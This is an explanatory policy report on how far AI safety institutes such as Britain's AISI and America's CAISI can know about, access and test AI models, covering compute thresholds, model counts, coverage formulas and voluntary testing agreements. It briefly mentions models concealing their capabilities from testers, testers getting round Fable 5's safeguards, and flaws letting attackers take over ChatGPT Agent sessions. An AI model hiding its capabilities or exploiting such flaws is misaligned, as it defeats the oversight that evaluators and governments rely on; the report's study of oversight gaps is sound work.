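# Whether a national AI safety institute can oversee AI without a complete inventory of who is building what

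## What would a government have to know to have a complete inventory of AI?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced artificial intelligence, usually without any power to compel the companies that build it. Britain announced the first in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries. Ministers consult these bodies on large questions, such as whether people can keep AI under control. The British body, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about that question on 29 November 2026. AISI believed that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could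 outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

If Downing Street asked AISI whether the AI in Britain is safe, AISI could describe the models that companies have let it examine. It could not say how much of the country's AI those models account for, because nobody in government has a complete list of who is building AI, what they have built and where it runs. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for national registers of models, attributes this gap to governments having to rely on what developers volunteer. The EU has since begun to require developers to disclose more, but Britain has not.

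### What AI safety institutes do

Most AI safety institutes test and advise but do not regulate. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Evaluations were central to all their work, which included research, standards and international cooperation. An evaluation sets a model a series of tasks to find out, for example, whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them.

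The British institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says that the institute is "not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute saw its tests as a "supplementary layer of oversight" and would choose models by their estimated risk. That is a sensible way to use scarce staff time, but the institute can only choose from the models it has heard of. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but money doesn't remove this limit.

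Advising means passing test results to people who can act on them. Australia's AI Safety Institute says in *About us* that it supplies technical information to regulators, who then apply existing law in areas such as privacy, consumer protection and online safety. Regulating means setting binding rules and punishing those who break them. The clearest example among related bodies is the European Commission's AI Office. It runs evaluations much as an institute does, but Araujo and colleagues point out that it also regulates the market.

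An institute's name is a poor guide to what it does. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now lists it on a page titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the name changed because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Much of the institute's published work carries the older abbreviation. Under either name, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads evaluations and helps industry write voluntary standards.

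### Five things an inventory could list

"A list of all the AI" could mean at least five different lists.

| Unit | What one entry stands for | Who holds the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company, laboratory, public body or person that builds models | The developer |
| Training run | One computing job that creates or changes a model | The developer and, in part, whoever owns the computers |
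| Model | One trained program | The developer; everyone, if the developer publishes it |
| System | One product or service built on one or more models | The company that offers it |
| Deployment or agent | One organisation's use of a system, or one running copy that carries out tasks for a user | The organisation or user, if they keep records |

Larkfield, a hypothetical company, is one entry on a list of developers. To make its language model, Heron, its staff carry out thirty small trial runs, one very large run, and nine more that teach the result to follow instructions and write code, for a total of forty training runs. These runs produce four models worth keeping: a large general one, a small cheap one, one for programming, and a stronger one that Larkfield reserves for its own engineers.

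Larkfield sells access to the other three over the internet, and 500 businesses build products on them, including a tutoring app, a tool for sorting insurance claims and a service that answers hospital phones. If an average of 20 organisations adopt each product, Heron has 10,000 deployments. If each deployment starts 50 agents in a working day, the last list grows by 500,000 entries that day, most of which are out of date within minutes.

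The figures are made up, but the pattern is realistic, and the important feature is where the numbers multiply. Larkfield could fill in the first three lists accurately in an afternoon. For the list of systems, it could use its customer records, which will miss any customer that resells access. It knows very little about deployments. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the same split, in which developers hold the information on how a model was developed, while the information on its real use is held by the organisations using it, and often nobody collects it.

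Legal definitions don't match these units neatly. Those in *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act are among the most detailed anywhere. It defines a "provider" as someone who develops a model or system and also puts it on the market or into service, so a laboratory that trains a model and tells nobody may not be one. A "deployer" is a person or body using a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The article doesn't define training runs or agents. The European Commission advises that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, and adds that people use the word for many different kinds of thing. A list could therefore be complete under the Act and still omit much that a minister would expect to find on it.

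### Compute, open weights and internal deployment

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the training data well. Training compute is the count of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For language models a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word. If the large Heron model has 150 billion parameters and Larkfield trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the main run takes 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand specialised chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would finish the run in about 39 days.

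A compute threshold attaches a legal consequence to that number. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act gives two thresholds. A model that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and that can generate language, or images or video from text, will normally count as a general-purpose model. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model matches the most capable ones in existence. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this higher threshold, or of learning that it will. Heron is above 10^25 FLOP, but Larkfield could still argue that it is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as belonging to the same category if it judges the model capable enough.

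The main reason to count training operations, rather than test what a model can do, is that the count is available before there is a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that a developer can estimate it before training begins, from the model's design and the amount of data, and that companies have to do this anyway to plan such expensive runs. But the count is only a rough indicator of danger, because it measures the effort that goes into training.

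An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters, the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and modify it. If Larkfield published Heron's weights, its customer records would no longer show who was using the model, and it could not recall the copies. Some of those who downloaded Heron would train it further and produce derivative models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron that is about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than most modifications need, so hundreds of derivatives could circulate without any of the companies that made them counting as providers.

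Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without public release. Larkfield's fourth model, which only its engineers can use, is an example. Internal deployment matters because, as AISI's letter to the Prime Minister shows, AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so some of the most consequential use may happen where no customer sees it. EU law covers some internal use. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the Commission treats internal use as a release if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. Whether EU law covers Larkfield's private model therefore depends on what the engineers do with it.

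### Existence, access and power

A complete inventory would show which AI systems exist, but that alone would not let a government oversee them. It would not provide access to the models or the power to act on what testers find, and a government can have any one of the three without the others.

Governments often know who is building AI without having access to the models. AISI has no legal power to make companies share theirs. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The British government regained access after 17 days. It already knew who the developers were, so a list would not have restored access sooner. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) had described this weakness in April, noting that developers give access to models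 in Britain at their own discretion and can withdraw it at any time.

Access also comes in degrees. Testers with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, while those with white-box access can examine its parameters and internal workings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that outside evaluators still get inconsistent access, little information that they can verify, and days rather than weeks for testing. The developer also knows things that a short test is unlikely to reveal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the training data, safety problems found during development and the results of internal evaluations. Even full access may not show what a model can do if, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns, the model can conceal its capabilities from testers.

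An institute can also have access to a model without having power over its developer. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model with open weights on 16 June 2026, and NIST lists an assessment of it by CAISI. Because the weights were public, the American testers did not need Z.ai's cooperation, but they gained no say over what it releases next. British testers are in a similar position with the companies that do cooperate, because the developer still decides what to release. Burnham responded to AISI's warning by asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Companies could decline this request.

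Regulators commonly have legal power over companies they don't know about. The European Commission can demand technical documentation from providers of general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that break the rules. But it can't use these powers against a developer it has never heard of.

### Coverage and the routes to knowledge

No government has the full list, so what matters in practice is how much of it a given scheme reaches. Coverage by number is the share of all developers, models or systems that a scheme reaches, counting each equally. Weighted coverage is the same share with each weighted by its importance, such as its training compute or number of users. The two can differ greatly, because a scheme that reaches five out of a hundred developers may still reach most of the computing power.

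*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls this kind of knowledge "regulatory visibility", and governments have three main ways to get it: voluntary testing, notification, and registers of systems in use. In voluntary testing, a developer chooses to give a government body access to a model, often before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces such arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Notification is a legal duty to tell an authority about a model or developer when a set condition is met, such as the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Notification alone gives the authority information about a model but not access to it. For a register of systems in use, the hospital or insurer using a product, or its supplier, enters it on an official list, often without naming who trained the underlying model. All three methods depend on organizations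 reporting their own models or systems. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds whistleblowers as a source that doesn't depend on self-reporting, though the law would have to protect them when they take what they know to the authorities.

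## How many developers and models are there, and how can coverage be measured?

Coverage is the share of existing models that an institute has tested. The institute knows how many it has tested, but nobody knows the total. Researchers have made reasonable estimates for the largest models, which are the easiest to count because few organisations can afford to train them.

### Models above the compute thresholds

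The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI development. Its list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. The other developers include Meta, Huawei, the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch put only two models above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

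To find the models, Epoch reviewed the releases of seven companies that it knew had enough chips. It then looked for high scores on benchmarks and leaderboards, including Chinese ones, and for large models among the most downloaded. Working out the training compute was harder, because developers rarely publish it. Epoch rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. It calculated most of the nine from a known parameter count and amount of training data, using the rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens). The nine also include Inflection-2, the only entry for which Epoch cites a directly reported compute figure.

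Epoch infers many of the low-precision estimates from test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate compute for other models. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, an error that can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch also found 22 models that it believes are below the threshold, though it can't rule out that they exceed it. If all 22 did, the number of models above the threshold would rise from 33 to 55.

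Estimating has become harder since then. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch's figures, reported on 2 December 2026 that Epoch's database held 1,102 "notable" models, for example ones that had set a record or come into wide use. About half have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is not among them, although it set a record on Epoch's index of capabilities (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic may train with less compute than its rivals, but it seems likelier that outsiders have no figure for its latest models.

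Counts of smaller models are less complete. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), Epoch searches for models of this size through repositories, company announcements, research papers and non-English media, but may still have missed proprietary and secretive ones. If a developer has never announced a model, it won't be in any of these counts.

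### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would pass each threshold. They expected the total computing power in use for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Most training compute in those years went to the biggest models, and in 2023 those within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90%.

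The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. Each figure is a running total.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

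Early counts support the forecast. Epoch had found 24 models above 10^25 FLOP for 2024, compared with a forecast of 23, although Kumar and Manning had made an accurate forecast easier by setting that year's largest model to its actual size. By mid-2025, Epoch's count of 33 had already passed the low end of the forecast range for December.

Nobody can properly score the 2026 forecasts because so many of the newest models have no compute figure, but the column for 10^27 FLOP allows a partial check. Kumar and Manning expected about two such models by the end of 2026. The highest public estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, is just under 10^27 FLOP, so the known count is zero. That is within their forecast range, but a single disclosure from a developer could change the count.

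Epoch forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and how many developers compete. That is close to Kumar and Manning's 24. But both forecasts extrapolate from the same database of notable models and share its omissions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. Kumar and Manning expect these omissions to make their medians too low, particularly for models far smaller than the largest.

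They also warn that the forecasts don't show how many models a regulator will have to oversee, since developers will never offer some of them in its territory. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that chapter of the EU's code of practice wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have the strictest duties. They added that the 10^25 threshold might soon catch far more than the most advanced models. But even a hundred models could come from only fifteen developers, and an institute would find it much easier to keep track of the developers.

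### Why a threshold catches a changing group

GPT-4, one of the most capable models in the world in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train by Epoch's estimate. GPT-6 Astra took about 45 times as much. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP once covered a handful of leading models but now also covers many that are far behind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU's threshold is fixed while the compute used for the largest models doubles about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. In mid-2025, that change would have cut Epoch's list of models above the threshold from 33 to two.

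Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that moves with the largest model. A threshold that covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest would include about 15 models a year through 2028, with a range of roughly 6 to 35. An institute could plan its staffing around that. But a moving threshold makes sense only if a model is dangerous because it is ahead of other models. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a larger model appears.

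More efficient training has the opposite effect, because it lets capable models stay under the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that V3 needed roughly a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4, and reports that it came within about ten points of the newer GPT-4o on a combined quality score. OpenAI's GPT-5 also used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the long first stage of training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

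A developer can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability from a much cheaper training run, which may use far less compute than the threshold. In October 2025, New York's draft law had a clause to cover such models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

The hardest case for a threshold on training compute may be a model that uses extra computation when it answers. Such a model can answer a question many times and keep the best answer, or work through a long chain of reasoning before it replies. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a capability which would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses this extra computation. The EU's threshold doesn't count the extra computation. Epoch's method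 of inferring training compute from test scores is also unreliable for such models, so Epoch doesn't use it for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Replacing training with computation at the time of use is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

Kumar and Manning still regard training compute as a good first filter, because it is easy to measure and tends to rise with capability. An institute could reasonably start with it. But if the institute counted only models above 10^25 FLOP, its coverage could look better just because good models needed less compute to train.

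### Open models and agents

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, had 2.43 million public model repositories in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, an increase of more than 2,000 a day, according to theCUBE Research. Hugging Face can count repositories exactly because it hosts them, but a repository is only a folder of files, and many hold compressed or lightly modified versions of someone else's model. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's figure of 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, with about 200 more appearing each day.

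Lambert and Brand (2026) narrowed these repositories to about 1,500 mainline open models, or roughly one for every 2,000 repositories. The rest of the open ecosystem depends on these models, which come from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. An institute could keep a list of 1,500 models up to date, but it could not follow every copy and derivative, which carry no reliable mark of their origin.

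Counts of AI agents depend almost entirely on the definition. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 products as of 31 December 2025. They used language models to find 95 candidates and kept those that met their criteria. A product had to be open to the public, work without programming skills and handle many kinds of task with little supervision. It also needed a large following or a prominent developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion. These rules excluded agents that companies use only internally. Another list they consulted, AIAgentsList.com, has more than 600 entries.

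Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and gave the companies four weeks to correct it. Only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. For 135 of the 240 entries on safety, they found no public information. An institute that compiled its own list this way would know that the products exist but often little about how their developers had tested them.

The index counts products, and one product can run as millions of copies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon be running at once if they use cheap models. An institute could not usefully list that many agents one by one.

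### Who has the compute and the users

Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An institute that tested those three families would cover the models behind almost every agent, but not the tools and safeguards that each company adds.

Computing power is less concentrated than this suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five leading laboratories were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI, now part of SpaceX. The total is about 6.1 million. The margins of error are wide, particularly for Google and Meta, which also use their chips for other purposes.

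The total in operation worldwide was about 16 million, or 12 million if new chips take longer to install. The five laboratories had about 38% of the total, or 51% if it was 12 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that they probably had less than half, although OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their share. Epoch thinks the rest goes to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and other uses such as recommending videos and advertisements.

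The computing capacity outside the five laboratories is more than enough to train a frontier model, though that doesn't mean anyone is hiding one. Epoch estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time. At that rate, one per cent of the about 10 million H100-equivalents outside the laboratories could support a few.

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries, including Britain. Most large training runs will therefore happen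 beyond the reach of the government of any institute outside the United States and China.

A small share of open models accounts for nearly all downloads. According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of repositories on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

### Coverage by number and by weight

When use is so uneven, an institute's weighted coverage can be very different from its coverage by number. The formula for the weighted figure is:

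weighted coverage = total weight of the models tested ÷ total weight of all models

Suppose there are 100 models and ten of them account for 90% of use, at 9% each. An institute that tests eight of those ten has covered 8% of models by number and 72% by use. A minister who wants to know how much of the public's AI use involves tested models needs the second figure. Both figures may be of little help if the minister is worried about an obscure model that could help with a cyberattack.

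Download counts are easy to obtain, but weighting coverage by them would direct testers to the wrong models. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models on the site in July 2026. The leader, with 9.1% of the sample's downloads, was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that a computer can compare them. A safety institute has little reason to test it. Models with fewer than a billion parameters accounted for 83% of all downloads from the site, according to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026). Friedman also cautions that a download is only a retrieval of files and doesn't measure how much anyone then runs the model.

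Training compute is a better guide to capability, but weighting by it has the same weaknesses as a compute threshold. Weighting by customers gives no weight to a model that its developer uses only internally, even if that model is the most capable of all. Ideally an institute would weight by risk, but it can't know a model's risk with any confidence until it has tested the model. It is probably most practical to report coverage under two or three weightings and name the important models that each one underweights.

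### Known, accessible and tested in time

An institute can test a model only if it knows that the model exists and can get access to it, and the results are of most use if they arrive before release. Coverage is the product of three shares:

coverage = share known × share of those accessible × share of those tested in time

Suppose the institute knows of 90 out of 100 models, gets access to 70% of those (63), and tests 80% of the 63 in time (about 50). Coverage is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.5. The three shares can count models equally or weight them, as long as all three use the same method.

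Each share must be a share of the models remaining after the previous step. If the 0.7 meant 70% of all models, the institute would have access to 70 of them rather than 63, and multiplying by 0.9 would adjust for the unknown models twice.

The formula can help an institute decide what to improve. In this illustration, a complete inventory would raise the first share from 0.9 to 1 and coverage from 50% to 56%. Raising access from 0.7 to 0.9, with the inventory still incomplete, would raise coverage to 65%. The 56% is probably too high, because it assumes that the ten newly discovered models would be as accessible as the others, and developers who had avoided notice may not want to cooperate. If the institute got access to only two of the ten, and tested 80% of those in time, coverage would be about 52%.

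Different figures could reverse the answer. If an institute knew of only half of all models but had secured access to almost all of those, it would do much better to look for the missing half. It can measure the second and third shares from its own files, but the first depends on how many models it doesn't know about.

### Estimating how many developers are missing

Biologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch. If 80% of the second batch have marks, they conclude that they marked about 80% of the fish in the lake. The method, called capture-recapture, works with lists too. If n1 is the number of names on the first list, n2 the number on the second, and m the number on both, the estimated total is:

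N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Suppose a hypothetical register lists 40 developers and an independent list has 30, with 24 names on both. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24, or 50 developers, so the register covers an estimated 80% of them. This is also the share of the second list that appears on the register (24 of 30). Together the lists contain 46 different developers, so the method implies that four more are on neither.

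The calculation assumes that developers on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other. For AI developers this is almost certainly false. A famous company has lawyers who know about the register, and researchers compiling an independent list will think of it first. An obscure company may be missing from both lists. The next table, which also uses invented figures, shows how much this can change the estimate.

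| | Exist | On the register | On the independent list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous developers | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Obscure developers | 50 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| All developers | 70 | 40 | 30 | 24 |

The bottom row has the same 40, 30 and 24 as before, so the formula again gives 50 developers and 80% coverage. But there are 70 developers, and the register covers 57% of them. The famous developers appear on both lists and inflate the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. This mistake can't be detected from the three totals, because they would be the same with 22 famous developers and 72 obscure ones, and the register would then cover only 43%.

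Applying the formula to each group separately partly solves this problem. For the obscure developers it gives 20 × 10 ÷ 4 = 50, which is correct, and adding the 20 famous ones gives 70. This works only if somebody can sort the developers sensibly into groups. The result is also fragile because only four names overlap, and one fewer would raise the estimate for the obscure group from 50 to 67.

Other errors can make the register look less complete than it is. The overlap will be too small if researchers deliberately look for developers missing from the register, or if clerks fail to recognise the same company under two names. If clerks missed three of the 24 matches, the estimated total would rise from 50 to 57 and the register's apparent coverage would fall to 70%.

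A comparison from the EU shows how hard the matching can be. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one, which implies 66% coverage (39 of 59). But the lab had trouble deciding what counted as one model. Google published single documents for whole families of models, while OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may or may not need its own. The lab also found some summaries only by accident, so it may have missed others.

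The 66% figure also combines groups with very different results. The lab could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and others had recently released models. The lab had no second list of models, so it could not use capture-recapture to estimate how many it had never come across.

Epoch's database would be the obvious second list for a government that wanted to try the method on frontier developers, but Epoch looks first at companies with known stocks of chips, high scores or many downloads, and those are the companies most likely to be on an official register already. A list drawn from a source unconnected with publicity, such as chip sales, would give a less biased estimate. Even then, the method can't count developers that have no chance of appearing on either list. A laboratory that buys its chips through intermediaries and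 announces nothing adds nothing to n1, n2 or m, so the formula gives the same answer however many such laboratories there are.

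## How much do voluntary testing agreements cover?

Government testers have used voluntary agreements to examine many of the leading American models before release, but they have seen very little from anyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all let an institute examine unreleased models. No Chinese company is known to have done so. The three American companies still decide whether to share each model. In September 2026, the White House asked two of them not to share new models with Britain until American agencies had tested them.

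### How a model reaches an institute

Suppose a company called Larkfield has a voluntary testing agreement with an institute. When a new version of its large general model, Heron, is nearly ready, Larkfield's managers decide whether to submit it. They probably will, because it is about to go on sale and discovering a serious problem after launch would be expensive. They have less reason to submit the stronger model that only Larkfield's engineers use.

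The managers also choose which version the testers see. Testing Heron with its safeguards shows what a customer could get it to do, while testing it without them shows what it could do if the safeguards failed. Larkfield might share the version without safeguards only with testers it trusts. If Larkfield keeps training Heron after giving the testers access, the test results will be for a slightly different model from the one it sells.

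Testing before release often happens in the last weeks or days before launch. The testers may get only black-box access, through a remote connection. Larkfield can choose to give them more, such as the design of its safeguards. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it let AISI probe unreleased versions of the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. That year CAISI also found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Used together, the flaws let an attacker take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

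The testers report to Larkfield in private, and Larkfield decides what to fix and when to launch. The findings are published later, if at all. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it, but they published their report four weeks after the release. Their report on OpenAI's o1 came out 13 days after that model's release.

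AISI also publishes results that combine many models. Britain's AI minister cited one from May in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). AISI had found that since late 2024 the longest cyber tasks that frontier models could be relied on to finish had been doubling in length every five months, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend.

### Which developers and models the institutes have tested

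Voluntary access has had gaps from the start. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a committee of MPs found the following year that Britain's new AI safety institute could not access some developers' models. The MPs asked the next government to name the companies that had refused.

Since then AISI has had access to some of the world's most capable models. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces in *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister said AISI had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Another speaker said AISI had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards. More recently, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, two OpenAI models beat AISI's hardest hacking test in five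 hours.

The table lists some of the main tests and agreements on the public record. A dash means that none is widely known, but some may still exist because an institute can test a model without announcing it.

| Developer | Models tested | Agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both institutes, 2024); Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (AISI, 2026) | August 2024 |
| OpenAI | o1 (both institutes, 2024); ChatGPT Agent (CAISI, 2025); two models in AISI's hardest hacking test (2026) | August 2024 |
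| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro (AISI, 2025) | May 2026 |
| Microsoft, xAI | — | May 2026 |
| Meta, Mistral | — | — |
| DeepSeek | R1 and V3.1 (CAISI, 2025) | — |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026) | — |
| Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, MiniMax | — | — |

Two Chinese entries have tests because DeepSeek and Z.ai published their models' weights, which let CAISI download the models, but only once everyone else could. If a Chinese developer kept its best model private, neither institute could test it.

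Meta's position is less clear. MPs questioned representatives of Meta and three other companies in October about how they work with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Meta may therefore have dealings with AISI that neither side has publicised.

Britain's stated ambition was much wider than this record. In February 2025 the government told Parliament that the institute would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). The institute needs only staff time to test open models, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test closed ones, and a Chinese company has little obvious reason to show an unreleased model to a close ally of the United States.

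### How far the agreements could reach

The figures below give a rough upper limit on how much the American agreements cover. They make the generous assumption that every company with a CAISI agreement submits every model it makes. The limit depends on what is counted. The figures combine the agreements in the table above with Epoch AI's estimates and the index of 30 widely used AI agents.

| What is counted | Share linked to companies with a CAISI agreement |
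|---|---|
| Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 | At least 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 | At least 20 of 33 (61%) |
| AI computing power in use, December 2025 | About 32% to 43%, leaving out Microsoft |
| Agents in the index built on these companies' models | Nearly all of 30 |

The third row shows the share of the world's chips that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were using. Together they were using about 5.1 million H100-equivalents, out of a world total of 16 million or 12 million, depending on how quickly new chips come into service.

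The agreements cover the developers of the models behind nearly every agent in the index, but a third of the developers above the EU's threshold. The first figure is more useful for judging what ordinary customers are exposed to, and the second for judging the risk that a developer whose models nobody has tested will produce something dangerous.

All four figures leave out models that a company uses only internally, and none of them measures whether tests happen in time. An agreement can raise the second and third terms in the coverage formula (share known × share accessible × share tested in time). It does almost nothing to raise the first, because an institute has to know about a developer before the two can sign an agreement.

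### The American arrangements of 2026

CAISI's agreements of 5 May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the two companies that had signed in 2024. An executive order of 2 June provided for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to any "covered frontier model". The order created no licensing system, so developers do not need the government's permission to release a model. The threshold for covered models is classified.

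The government may have good security reasons for keeping the threshold secret, since a precise description of a dangerous capability could help an adversary. But the secrecy means that nobody outside government can work out how many models the order covers, or check whether a given release should have been covered. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is crude, but anyone with a decent estimate of a model's training compute can apply it.

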